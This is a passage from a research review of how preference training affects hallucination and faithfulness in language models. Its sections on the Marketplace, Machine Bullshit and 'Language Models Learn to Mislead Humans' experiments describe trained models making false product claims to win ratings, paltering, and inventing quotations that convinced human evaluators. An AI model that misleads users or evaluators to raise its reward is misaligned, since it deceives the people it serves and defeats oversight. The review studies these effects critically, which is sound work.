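*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) applied ordinary DPO to seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini rated the factuality of each answer from 0 to 10, and answers rated below 5 counted as hallucinations. The effect was not consistent across models, as the hallucination rate rose in five and fell in two. The average only went from 22.0% to 22.1% because the two models that improved had the highest initial rates, above 40%. Instruction-tuned models have often had preference training already, so this experiment may show only the effect of adding more.

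Olmo 3 allows a cleaner comparison because its developer published a checkpoint from each training stage. *Stick to What You Know* found that the 7B Instruct model made more supported claims after DPO than after SFT, and refused more often. The later stage of reinforcement learning on checkable answers raised the share of its claims that were supported. This is the opposite of what happened to the biographies in *FLAME*, and Olmo 3 is a much newer model with a more typical recipe.

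Training can also make errors more confident. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked five base models and their instruction-tuned versions 22,267 trivia questions. The tuned versions gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with an average probability of at least 95% per token. For Qwen3-8B, the count rose from 50 to 1,768. Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 percentage points.

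The chat format explains part of the rise. When Huang and colleagues gave three of the tuned models the same bare prompts as the base models, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models.

Preference training may not be necessary for this effect. Confident errors rose 14-fold in Mistral 7B, and the 2023 report that Huang and colleagues cite describes no preference stage for the Instruct model. But they conclude from stage-by-stage measurements of a Llama 3.1 8B model that SFT narrows the choice of answers and preference training then widens the top answer's lead, even when that answer is wrong.

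Huang and colleagues' questions, like Gekhman and colleagues', can't show whether a model adds names, but the results suggest that wrong names become harder to catch. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each question that had produced a confident error, the same wrong name kept coming back in 68% of cases. Kalai and colleagues' fix, having the model answer twice, would miss most of these errors.

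### A shopping assistant trained to please

In the experiments described so far, the reward was at most indirectly linked to errors. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shop called Marketplace, in which a false answer can directly earn a better rating. A customer sees three products and their prices, needs one feature, and asks a chat assistant which products have it. The assistant's prompt contains a table of eight features for each product, some marked as not specified. The customer can't see the table.

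Llama 3.1 70B, rather than people, gave the feedback during training. It played the customer, decided what to buy, and chose the better of two conversations before learning whether the product had the feature. The team collected 11,000 of these choices and used most of them to train Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with DPO or PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. As training went on, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while the actual value of their purchases fell.

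*Machine Bullshit* (2025), by Liang, Hu and an overlapping team, tested these models more closely. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth. The team made three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios, changing only the table's entry for the cheapest product, and measured how often the assistant claimed that this product had the feature.

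| Feature in the assistant's table | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after | Llama 2 7B, before | Llama 2 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

The assistant has a source, although it has nothing to summarise. A claim about an unspecified feature is an extrinsic hallucination, and a claim about an absent feature is an intrinsic one. Both types became several times as common. Longer answers are unlikely to explain the increase, because each answer counts only once, for one feature.

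When the researchers asked the model directly whether a product had the feature, its answers suggested that training had changed what it claimed much more than what it believed. Missing knowledge therefore can't explain this result, though it might explain the one in *FLAME*.

The team also had OpenAI's o3-mini look for four behaviours in the Marketplace conversations. After training, more than 80% of answers received a perfect satisfaction rating from the simulated evaluator, a rise of 48%. (The paper gives its increases as percentages and probably means percentage points.)

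| Behaviour | Meaning | Increase in Marketplace | Increase across 100 other assistant roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent praise without content | 39.8% | 9.4% |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead by omission | 57.8% | 7.9% |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers such as "may" or "some" | 26.8% | 9.9% |
| Unverified claims | Confident statements without evidence | 55.6% | 9.4% |

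These labels are less reliable than the results for product features. People who judged a sample of 30 answers barely agreed, and for weasel words their agreement was close to chance. For unverified claims, the behaviour nearest to unsupported detail, o3-mini's labels matched the majority judgment on 90% of the answers. The team doesn't report the length of the answers, and a longer answer has more room for all four behaviours.

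Marketplace gives the assistant an unusually strong reason to mislead. The customer has named the one thing that will please them, can't check the answer, and gives the rating before the product arrives. In the toy model's terms, $q$ is zero and the reward for the false claim is large. The increases were much smaller in roles outside the shop, where the model had no such training.

The reward also favours a particular false statement, not detail in general. In one published example, a customer needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before training, the assistant correctly names the two models that have one, but adds that such filters capture 99.97% of particles as small as 0.3 microns, a figure that isn't in the table. After training, it drops the figure and recommends a cheaper model whose filter type the table doesn't specify, calling it "a popular choice among our customers". The second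 answer is much more misleading, but an entity count would rank it as better because it has fewer unsupported specifics.

*RLHS* includes a control experiment with the same shop, models and training methods, in which the simulated customer saw the outcome of the purchase before giving a rating. In this version, the value of the purchases and the customer's satisfaction both rose during training. The model was under pressure to please the customer in both versions, so the harm must have come from asking for a rating before the customer could know whether the answer was true.

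### Wrong answers that convince people

All the raters in *FLAME* and Marketplace were models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes models better at convincing people. One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. A Llama 2 7B model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model wrote short programs.

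The training rewards for QuALITY came from two reward models trained on human judgements. One was trained on people's assessments of arguments about these passages, and the other on the votes of users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chat models. For programming, the reward was simulated by checking whether a program passed the two easiest tests, to imitate evaluators who write only a few simple ones.

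Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with the passage on the screen and three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge programs, with ten minutes per program. Both versions of the model, before and after training, were judged on the same 250 questions. The evaluators didn't know which version had written an answer, and nobody saw a question twice. The rate at which they approved wrong answers is based only on questions that both versions got wrong.

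| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before | After | Wrong answers approved, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgements of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their answers more often. With the first reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both before and after the models were trained, so they weren't simply trying less hard. Wen and colleagues describe no control for the length of the arguments.

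Invented evidence was one of the things that persuaded people. Both versions of the model made up evidence, but people found the trained model's inventions more convincing. In one example about open-access publishing, the model before training gave a loose general argument for the wrong answer. After training, it presented supposed quotations from the text, with named researchers, years and dollar amounts. Wen and colleagues classed this evidence as fabricated, but the evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics" showed the answer was correct. This is the clearest case in these experiments of false specifics persuading someone, but it is only one example.

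However, the experiment has a serious flaw, at least as a test of normal RLHF. The inputs listed for the QuALITY reward models in Wen and colleagues' appendix don't include the passage. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and argue that bugs of this kind may explain much of the result. The model being trained was given only the opening of each passage, which they estimate was too little to determine the answer in about 88% of cases. It could hardly learn to answer correctly from so little text, and the reward model couldn't check its answers without the passage.

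Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer Llama model and better prompts. Accuracy rose to more than 70%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The choice of model or prompt therefore also affects the result. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or the other two versions of the experiment.

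The original team replied that they had left out the passage on purpose, to imitate raters who don't have time to read it. That is reasonable to study, but the paper calls its pipeline standard. The human results still show that training a model on a reward that can't detect errors makes it more convincing when it is wrong. They are poor evidence of how often this happens when the reward model is given the source.

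### When the evidence is on the page

A summariser doesn't need to remember facts about Marianne McAndrew if the article in its prompt supplies them, which removes one cause of the errors in *FLAME*. A model that makes a dozen more claims after DPO can take them from a long article and stay accurate. With a two-sentence item like the one about the Mill Road pool, it would soon have to rely on memory, and the people in local news are usually obscure. The findings of *FLAME* therefore apply more to summaries of short articles than of long ones.

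Marketplace shows that having the source in the prompt doesn't guarantee a faithful answer. The assistant had the table in its prompt throughout and contradicted it anyway, because the rater couldn't see it. For summaries, it matters whether the rater can see the article and has time to use it. Wen and colleagues' evaluators could see the passage, but at about 250 words a minute they could read only a fifth of it in three minutes. Even before training, they approved more than 40% of the wrong answers.

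A summary takes more checking than a single answer because raters have to check every name, but each check is easier because they can search the article for a name like "Helen Ward" in seconds. Raters also aren't hoping to see a particular name in the summary, the way a customer hopes a vacuum cleaner has a certain feature, so inventing a mayor should earn a smaller reward than falsely promising that feature.

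These differences suggest that preference training should do little harm to summaries when hired raters check them against short articles. The risk should be greater when the votes come from users of a chat service, who often ask for a summary because they don't want to read the document.

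## Training experiments in which the model has a source text

One of the first large RLHF experiments used hired raters and short texts, conditions in which preference training should harm faithfulness least. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts, and raters judged the summaries more accurate after RLHF than before. In two later experiments, however, models were less faithful to the text in the prompt after preference training than after SFT. Neither experiment tested whether a preference for added detail was the cause.

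### Reddit posts and well-trained raters

The models had 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Stiennon and colleagues first fine-tuned them (SFT) on Reddit posts paired with the posters' own summaries, called TL;DRs ("too long; didn't read"). Hired raters then compared nearly 65,000 pairs of summaries, and the team used their choices for RLHF. The SFT and RLHF models therefore differ only in the last stage of training.

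Raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7 on four qualities. One was accuracy, the degree to which the post states what the summary states, which means the same as faithfulness. The RLHF models scored higher than the SFT models on all four, most clearly on coverage (how much of the post's important information a summary includes). The larger RLHF model got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for its SFT version.

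In one published example, a 20-year-old asks for advice about a first date at the beach. The SFT model's summary mentions a date with a girl the writer met a few days ago, the beach, and the request for advice. The RLHF model's summary says that this is the writer's first date ever, that it is tomorrow, that the two will cycle there, and that the writer is nervous and excited. The post contains all these details, so this summary resembles the specific version of the pool summary rather than the embellished one.

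RLHF also made the summaries longer, even with a 48-token limit. Length explains about a third of the gap in raters' preferences between the larger RLHF model and its SFT version. With length controlled, raters still preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the posters' own about 65% of the time.

I see at least two reasons why RLHF might have improved accuracy here.

 

One is the instructions given to the raters. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to somebody who can't read it. They trained the raters to apply that standard, answered their questions in a chat room and kept checking their work. The raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%). In the toy model's terms, such raters probably have a high $q$.

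The other is the starting point. The SFT models had learned from posters' own summaries, and posters know things that their posts leave out, as did the BBC journalists whose opening sentences taught earlier models to add detail. RLHF may have removed a habit of adding detail that SFT had introduced. Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to collect an equally large set of high-quality summaries for SFT, so we don't know whether training on better examples would have had the same effect.

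The experiment is a weaker test of names in particular, because people asking Reddit for personal advice rarely name anyone. However, without any training on news articles, the RLHF models got higher overall scores on CNN/Daily Mail articles than the SFT models trained on Reddit.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested their reward models on edited summaries. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time, so it was good at detecting this kind of intrinsic hallucination. When raters made small edits to improve a summary, the model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, nearly as often as other people preferred it (84.1%).

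The reward model did much worse when an improvement made the summary shorter, preferring the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. Deleting an unsupported name shortens the summary, so a reward model with this bias could teach a model to keep such names even if raters disapprove of them. In this experiment, accuracy rose despite the bias.

### InstructGPT against two baselines

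The results for InstructGPT look equally favourable at first. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers to closed-domain tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the base model. The answer to a closed-domain task, such as summarising a supplied passage or answering a question about it, should contain only information from the prompt.

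But GPT-3 had neither SFT nor RLHF, so this comparison can't separate their effects. OpenAI's January 2022 announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, also includes the SFT model. The announcement's figures combine models of different sizes.

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT (SFT and RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with made-up information, closed-domain tasks | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
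| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Answers appropriate for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

All of the improvement came from SFT, and RLHF reversed part of it. The rate of made-up information more than doubled from the SFT model to InstructGPT, and the increase would be larger with the paper's figure of 21% for InstructGPT.

GPT-3 is a poor baseline because it often doesn't attempt the task. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a list of similar requests about gravity, relativity and the big bang. A model that responds this way will include material that isn't in the prompt.

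TruthfulQA scores moved in the opposite direction, doubling between SFT and RLHF. This benchmark tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The same training seems to have made the models more factual but less faithful to their sources, so researchers who measure only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

The labelling instructions may well explain why RLHF made grounding worse here, even though it had improved accuracy on Reddit posts. OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data for InstructGPT, whereas the definition of quality for the Reddit summaries included faithfulness. The SFT models also differed. InstructGPT's had learned from answers by hired contractors, and its rate of 7.8% left little room for improvement.

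Answer length is another possible explanation for the increase. Raters marked each answer as containing made-up information or not, so a longer answer had more chances to include some. If such errors occur independently and at a constant rate per word, answers would have to be about 2.3 times as long for the share containing them to rise from 7.8% to 17.2%. RLHF lengthened answers by that factor in the WebGPT experiment by Singhal and colleagues. It probably lengthens summaries less than open-ended answers, but length could still account for much of the increase.

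The comparison also has two smaller complications. OpenAI mixed some ordinary pretraining text into the RLHF stage, so preferences weren't the only new influence on the model. It also used the reward model to choose which SFT model to keep, so preferences had some influence on the SFT baseline.

Still, this is probably the best evidence for the hypothesis among experiments that give the model a source. It uses real human preferences, an SFT baseline and tasks that call for grounding. The label covers invented content of any kind, not just names, so the result supports a loss of grounding but doesn't show that extra names caused it.

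The low SFT rate is also relevant to the rival explanation that unfamiliar facts are to blame. OpenAI trained on the SFT data for 16 passes, more than the 5 to 10 after which fine-tuning on unknown facts started to do real harm in the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues. The SFT model still rarely made things up on closed-domain tasks. Perhaps the example answers for those tasks took their facts from the prompt and so taught the model to do the same.

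### Less faithful without RLHF

However, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dancing in Chains*, made a model less faithful with instruction tuning alone (SFT on a broad mix of requests and answers). They first trained LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, on tasks that depend on a supplied text, including summarizing CNN/Daily Mail articles. They then trained it on about 257,000 general instructions, leaving out examples that came with a text to work from.

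For summaries and longer answers, a separate model scored faithfulness by estimating whether a sentence in the source implied each sentence in the output. The average score fell from 0.82 to 0.55 after instruction tuning, while the score for following open-ended instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.74.

The prompts don't explain this loss of faithfulness, because they included an instruction not to add new information. Length doesn't fully explain it either. Outputs much longer than the reference answer lost the most faithfulness, but outputs no longer than the reference also lost a great deal.

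Some of the fall may be an artefact of the metric. A model trained on CNN/Daily Mail summaries copies a lot from the article, and copied sentences are the easiest to match to a source. If instruction tuning made the model paraphrase more, its score would drop even if it added nothing that wasn't in the article. The model may also have lost some of what it learned in earlier training, as models tend to when they are trained on something else.

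The reverse experiment suggests that this kind of forgetting is common. Wu and colleagues took Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B tuned on conversations, and trained it on the tasks with a supplied text. It became more faithful, but its instruction-following score fell by 37.9%. In a smaller sample restricted to answers of about the same length as before, the score still fell by 22.0%.

The main consequence for the hypothesis is that a chat model can be less faithful than an earlier version of itself without any RLHF. Someone who measured a grounded model at 0.82 and its chat version at 0.55, knowing only that the chat version went through "alignment", would naturally but wrongly blame human preferences for this drop. Lin and colleagues likewise found that SFT accounted for much of the loss of accuracy in biographies.

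However, human preferences did influence two of the instruction datasets. ShareGPT consists of conversations that users had with ChatGPT, which was trained with RLHF. For the other dataset, Wu and colleagues kept only answers that people had rated well. As with Tülu 3's SFT data, a model that imitates such answers may pick up habits that the preferences encouraged.

Mixing the two kinds of training data helped, but adding a selection step gave the best results. The mixed model wrote several outputs for each prompt, automatic judges scored them for faithfulness, instruction following and task performance, and Wu and colleagues trained the model further on the highest-scoring ones. Training on 8,000 of these examples raised faithfulness by up to 18.8% over mixing alone, while instruction following held steady. Training on preferred outputs can therefore improve faithfulness when faithfulness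 is one of the criteria for choosing them.

### Documents that make false claims

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed stage-by-stage evidence. It examines what happens when a model has to summarise a document that it would normally contradict.

They wrote 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words, in the style of an institutional report. The documents in each pair differ only in their central claim, which each document presents as the conclusion of a large study. In an invented example, one document would conclude that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, and the other that it lowers it. A faithful summary reports whichever conclusion the document reached. It may separately note that the conclusion is wrong, because a reader can still tell what the source said.

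A language model judged whether each summary was faithful, and its yes-or-no verdicts agreed closely with people's (a kappa of 0.952). The main measure is the gap in the rate of faithful summaries between documents with the acceptable claim and documents with the conflicting one. A model that summarises 98% of the first group faithfully and 78% of the second has a gap of 20 percentage points. The design is clever because a model that is simply bad at summarising will do badly on both versions and show no gap.

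All 22 models did well on the acceptable claims when asked directly for a summary, and all had a gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. The gap for Llama 3.1 was 7.2 points at 8 billion parameters and 26.1 at 70 billion.

The gap depended on the document's topic. It was largest for safety-related documents, which contain medical or scientific misinformation or social prejudice. It was smaller for documents with false arithmetic or false everyday facts, and close to zero for those on contested political, moral and scientific questions, where a model has no firm answer of its own.

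### From SFT to DPO

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 have public checkpoints from each stage of training, so Zahraei and colleagues could see when the gap appeared.

| Model | Gap after SFT | Gap after DPO | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 points | 26.1 points | 19.8 points |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 points | 31.2 points | 27.0 points |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.0 points | 11.3 points | 6.3 points |

The later stage of reinforcement learning on checkable answers changed little. The gap fell to 23.2 points for Tülu 3 8B and stayed about the same, at 31.4, for the 70B model. This would be expected if the reward in that stage doesn't depend on how the model reports a source.

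DPO also made the failures harder to notice. On safety-related documents, the share of faithful summaries from Tülu 3 70B fell from 90.9% to 36.3% during DPO, while the share that reported the opposite of the source's claim, with no indication of the change, rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

(Zahraei and colleagues describe this as a shift from hedging to silent reversal. In these figures, though, only 2.3% of summaries hedged before DPO, so silent reversal was already the more common failure.)

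The templates probably make the problem look worse than it is in ordinary use. When seven models summarised 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, 37.2% to 45.7% of the summaries were unfaithful under a direct request. But the models mostly softened the claims, and only 2 of 4,592 responses reversed a claim without saying so. Because these posts have no matching version with an acceptable claim, the gap between the two can't be calculated, and some of the failures may have nothing to do with the misinformation.

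An explicit instruction to be faithful raised the typical model's rate of faithful summaries by 8.8 points, but lowered it for 5 of 15 models. Without the instruction, Gemma 3 12B often reported the false claim and added a separate disclaimer, which counts as faithful. The instruction forbade the model to add its own opinions or knowledge, and Gemma's rate fell by 26.3 points on one group of safety-related documents.

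Asking the model to reason first widened the gap for some of the larger models, from 26.1 to 40.7 points for Llama 3.1 70B.

### Is DPO to blame?

Zahraei and colleagues warn against attributing this result to DPO itself. These developers happened to use DPO, and another algorithm might have learned the same thing from the same preferences. Separating the effect of the algorithm from that of the preferences would require training several algorithms on identical data, which nobody in this study did.

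They ran the Tülu 3 recipe themselves, starting from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. SFT produced a gap of 9.7 points and DPO added another 12.1, so SFT accounted for over 40% of the final gap. That share is about the same as in the released Olmo 3 7B but much larger than in the released Tülu 3 models.

Zahraei and colleagues then repeated the run without the safety data, the examples that teach a model to handle harmful requests. The final gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, which they attribute to two effects that partly cancelled out. Faithfulness improved by 7.5 points on safety-related documents after DPO but got slightly worse on false facts and arithmetic. They call safety training a primary driver of unfaithfulness on safety-related topics, which seems fair, but most of the overall gap must have another source.

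The reward model released with Tülu 3 preferred the faithful summary to the unfaithful one in 97.4% of pairs on contested questions and in 78.6% of pairs on safety-related topics, so it does not generally favour distortion. But its preference for faithfulness is weakest on the topics where the models are least faithful, so it may still contribute to their unfaithfulness.

In theory, though, training on even a weak preference for faithful summaries should make them more common. One possible explanation is that the unfaithful summary wins by a large margin in the other 21.4% of safety-related pairs. The exact solution for RLHF shows that the size of a lead matters as well as how often it occurs. Another is that few training examples ask for a summary of a false document, and the model carries over a habit of correcting people that it learned from other kinds of request. Zahraei and colleagues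 mention that a second way of pairing the summaries gave a conflicting result, so I wouldn't put much weight on these percentages.

The experiment with rebuilt preferences is more convincing. Zahraei and colleagues changed the DPO pairs so that the faithful summary of a conflicting document was the preferred answer, and reran only the DPO stage. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. The algorithm stayed the same, so the choice of preferred answers matters a great deal. The remaining gap is close to the 9.7 points that SFT had produced in the earlier run.

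### Changed claims and added names

This is strong evidence that preference training can make a model less faithful to a source. It is much weaker evidence for the hypothesis about detail, because the study measures whether a summary keeps the source's main claim. If a document says smoking lowers the risk of cancer, a summary that says it raises the risk could contain exactly the same entities as a faithful summary, and both would have a source precision of 100%.

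Raters probably have a different motive as well. A rater who prefers the corrected claim wants the summary to be true, or at least harmless, and may not care how detailed it is. Some of the failures do add material that the source doesn't contain, such as calling a claim "debunked" or following it with a correction. These additions are extrinsic hallucinations, but they come from disagreement with the source.

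Zahraei and colleagues took a fixed set of faithful and unfaithful summaries and measured which ones Olmo 3 7B assigned higher probability at each stage of its training. On safety-related topics, its preference for faithful summaries fell at DPO and ended up weaker than in the base model. On other topics, DPO reduced the preference only slightly, and it even ended up stronger than in the base model. An article about a council closing a swimming pool is uncontroversial, so this particular problem should rarely arise when a model summarizes one.

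### Summaries with less feeling

Preference training can also remove content that belongs in a summary. In *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, and measured how much the emotional tone varied within each summary, with low variation meaning a flat, neutral text.

| Training | Variation in tone | Distance from the source's tone |
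|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.210 | 0.082 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.138 | 0.132 |
| SFT and RLHF (PPO) | 0.121 | 0.145 |

Both kinds of preference training made the summaries flatter and moved their tone further from the source's. A calm summary of an angry post loses the anger even if every statement in it is correct, and counting entities wouldn't detect that.

The direction of the effect is easier to trust than its size. In another of the study's tables, the variation for English summaries after RLHF is 0.54, so the tables can't be using the same scale. Krasitskii and colleagues also claim that RLHF preserves the facts, but this claim has little support because they measure factual consistency by word overlap with a reference summary, which doesn't show whether a summary is factually consistent.

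Their explanation is doubtful too. They attribute most of the flattening to the KL penalty, because summaries became flatter as the penalty grew stronger. But the penalty pulls a model back towards its SFT version, which had the most varied tone of the three, so a stronger penalty should have preserved more of the feeling. The reward seems a more likely cause, perhaps because raters prefer a neutral style or the reward model scores it higher.

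Preference training doesn't always flatten summaries. In the example from Stiennon and colleagues, the RLHF model's summary mentioned the writer's nerves and excitement, while the SFT model's left them out. This is only one case, but it again suggests that the effect of preference training depends on what raters are asked to reward.

### A count at each stage

None of these experiments tests the hypothesis directly by counting unsupported names before and after preference training. The public checkpoints of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 make such a count fairly easy, because it requires no new training. A researcher could have the SFT, DPO and final versions summarise the same recent articles, first at a fixed length and then at any length, and check the names in the summaries against the articles.

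The experiments should use both short and long articles, because a preference for detail should do the most harm when the source has no more real names to include.

The count should also cover what the summaries leave out or change. A summary that names fewer people but reverses the article's conclusion would look better grounded if only entities were counted, and *Emergent Unfaithfulness* reports results that suggest this could happen with articles about health or science. Checking for this would require reading a sample of the summaries alongside the articles.

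## Measurements of recent released models

The developers of Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini don't publish checkpoints from earlier training stages, so outside researchers can test only the finished models. These tests measure how well preference-trained models stick to a source, but not what preference training changed. The results depend heavily on the documents. In August 2025, the best models on Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* hallucinated in fewer than 1% of their summaries of short articles. Later that year, Vectara introduced a harder set of documents, and several leading models hallucinated in more than 10% of their summaries of those.

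### How the leaderboard works

Vectara sells software that answers questions from a company's own documents. For its leaderboard, it gives every model the same texts and the same instruction to summarise them. In the August version, Vectara used 1,000 short documents, mostly CNN/Daily Mail articles, and told the models to use only what the passage provided. Vectara's own detection program, HHEM, then scores each summary against its source between 0 and 1. The hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries that score below 0.5, which Vectara counts as hallucinated.

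The rate counts a summary with one wrong date the same as one that is invented throughout. It also combines contradictions with additions, and names with everything else, so it measures grounding in general and does not measure entity over-generation.

The leaderboard also reports an answer rate, because some models refuse to summarise some documents, often when a word in the text triggers a content filter. In August, Vectara calculated the hallucination rates from the 831 documents that every model had summarised, so a model couldn't improve its rate by refusing the difficult ones. The newer version scores each model on only the documents it summarises, so refusals are more of a concern. Vectara's chart of the top 25 models leaves out any that answered less than 95% of the time.

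The August table has 161 entries, some of which are the same model with different settings. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 0.7%, GPT-4o 1.5%, Claude Opus 4.1 4.2% and Llama 2-Chat 70B 5.9%. Falcon-7B-Instruct was last with 29.9%. Small differences near the top mean little, since the gap between Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o is only six or seven summaries out of 831.

### The harder documents

The newer set has more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. Vectara classifies about half as highly complex. One example is a passage from a technical manual about which pins on a chip determine how it starts up.

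| Model | August 2025, short documents | Newer set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | over 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% to 4.9%, depending on the setting | over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | over 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 13.6% |

Flash-Lite had the lowest rate on the newer set. In August it had been slightly worse than gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, so a model's good result on short news articles is a poor predictor of its performance on a manual or a contract. Developers have since replaced most of the models in both tables.

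Vectara attributes the higher rates to the new documents, and its results do show more hallucination in longer and more complex articles, but it also changed the instruction. The new instruction forbids inference and limits a summary to 20% of the original's length. That allows 2,000 words for a 10,000-word article, whereas the August summaries averaged well under 150 words for nearly every model. As with InstructGPT's answers, greater length alone could explain part of the increase.

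Developers could also have tuned their models on the August test, because Vectara had published the documents along with the models' summaries. The newer documents aren't public. There is no direct evidence that any developer tuned on the test, but doing so would produce the same pattern of low rates on the old set and higher rates on the new one.

The toy model predicts that a preference for detail does the most harm when an article has few names left to use, while these rates are worst for long articles. The two don't really conflict, because the leaderboard also counts misreadings, and there are many ways to misread a long technical document.

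### Longer summaries

The August table gives the average length of each model's summaries, which allows a rough test of whether wordier models hallucinate more.

| Average length of summary | Models | Median hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Under 70 words | 33 | 3.7% |
| 70 to 100 words | 110 | 4.3% |
| 100 words or more | 18 | 8.7% |

On the whole, models that write longer summaries have higher error rates. If every word were equally likely to introduce an error, lengthening a summary from 65 to 110 words would raise an error rate of 3.7% to about 6.2%, so the longest group is somewhat worse than length alone would predict. That group is small, though, and a third of its models are older or very small and might have done badly at any length.

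The five models with the highest rates in the table, all above 20%, don't fit the pattern. Their summaries averaged fewer than 76 words, but a model can misread an article even when its summary is short. Four of the five have 3 billion parameters or fewer. *HALoGEN*, which classified summarisation errors by hand, similarly found that one small model made most of the extrinsic ones.

Comparisons within a model family are better because they hold more constant, but their results are mixed. Summaries from IBM's Granite 8B grew from 74 words in version 3.0 to 120 in version 3.2, and the rate rose from 6.5% to 8.7%. For the 2B version, length grew from 82 words to 118 and the rate rose from 8.8% to 16.5%. Claude's summaries also grew, from 98 words for 3.7 Sonnet to 116 for Claude 4 Sonnet, but the rate hardly changed (4.4% and 4.5%). Longer summaries may raise the risk, but some developers have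 evidently found ways to prevent this.

### Models trained to reason

Most of the well-known models that exceeded 10% on the newer set are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Vectara notes this in its announcement and lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples. This pattern might suggest that reasoning training damages grounding, which can be checked against several closer comparisons in the August table.

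| Without reasoning, or with very little | Rate | With reasoning | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 8.0% | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 3.0% | QwQ-32B-Preview | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 4.5% |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 4.9% | GPT-5, high effort | 1.4% |

The first three pairs compare models with different training. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as V3, using large-scale reinforcement learning mostly on tasks with checkable answers. R1 hallucinated nearly four times as often as V3. The next versions of the two models hallucinated at about the same rate, because R1 improved and V3 got worse. QwQ hallucinated far more often than its Qwen relative, but QwQ's summaries were three times as long.

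In the last two pairs, the model is the same and only the amount of reasoning before the answer changes. More reasoning made no difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but GPT-5 did much better with it. So early reasoning training seems to have harmed grounding in some models, but the harm isn't inevitable.

None of this helps the hypothesis about raters much, because R1's reward came mostly from checkable answers rather than from people's choices.

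### How far to trust the automatic judge

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested HHEM and other detectors on summaries that are hard to judge. The team, many of whom work at Vectara, took passages from the company's leaderboard with summaries by ten models, and kept the passages on which five popular detectors disagreed most. Eleven annotators, most of them experts on hallucination, then marked the unsupported parts of 750 summaries.

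The best detector reached a balanced accuracy of 62%, where guessing gives 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's success rates on hallucinated and acceptable summaries. The version of HHEM behind the August leaderboard scored 55%. These figures are low partly because the team chose summaries on which detectors disagreed, so some detectors had to be wrong about each one. The same detectors do better on ordinary summaries.

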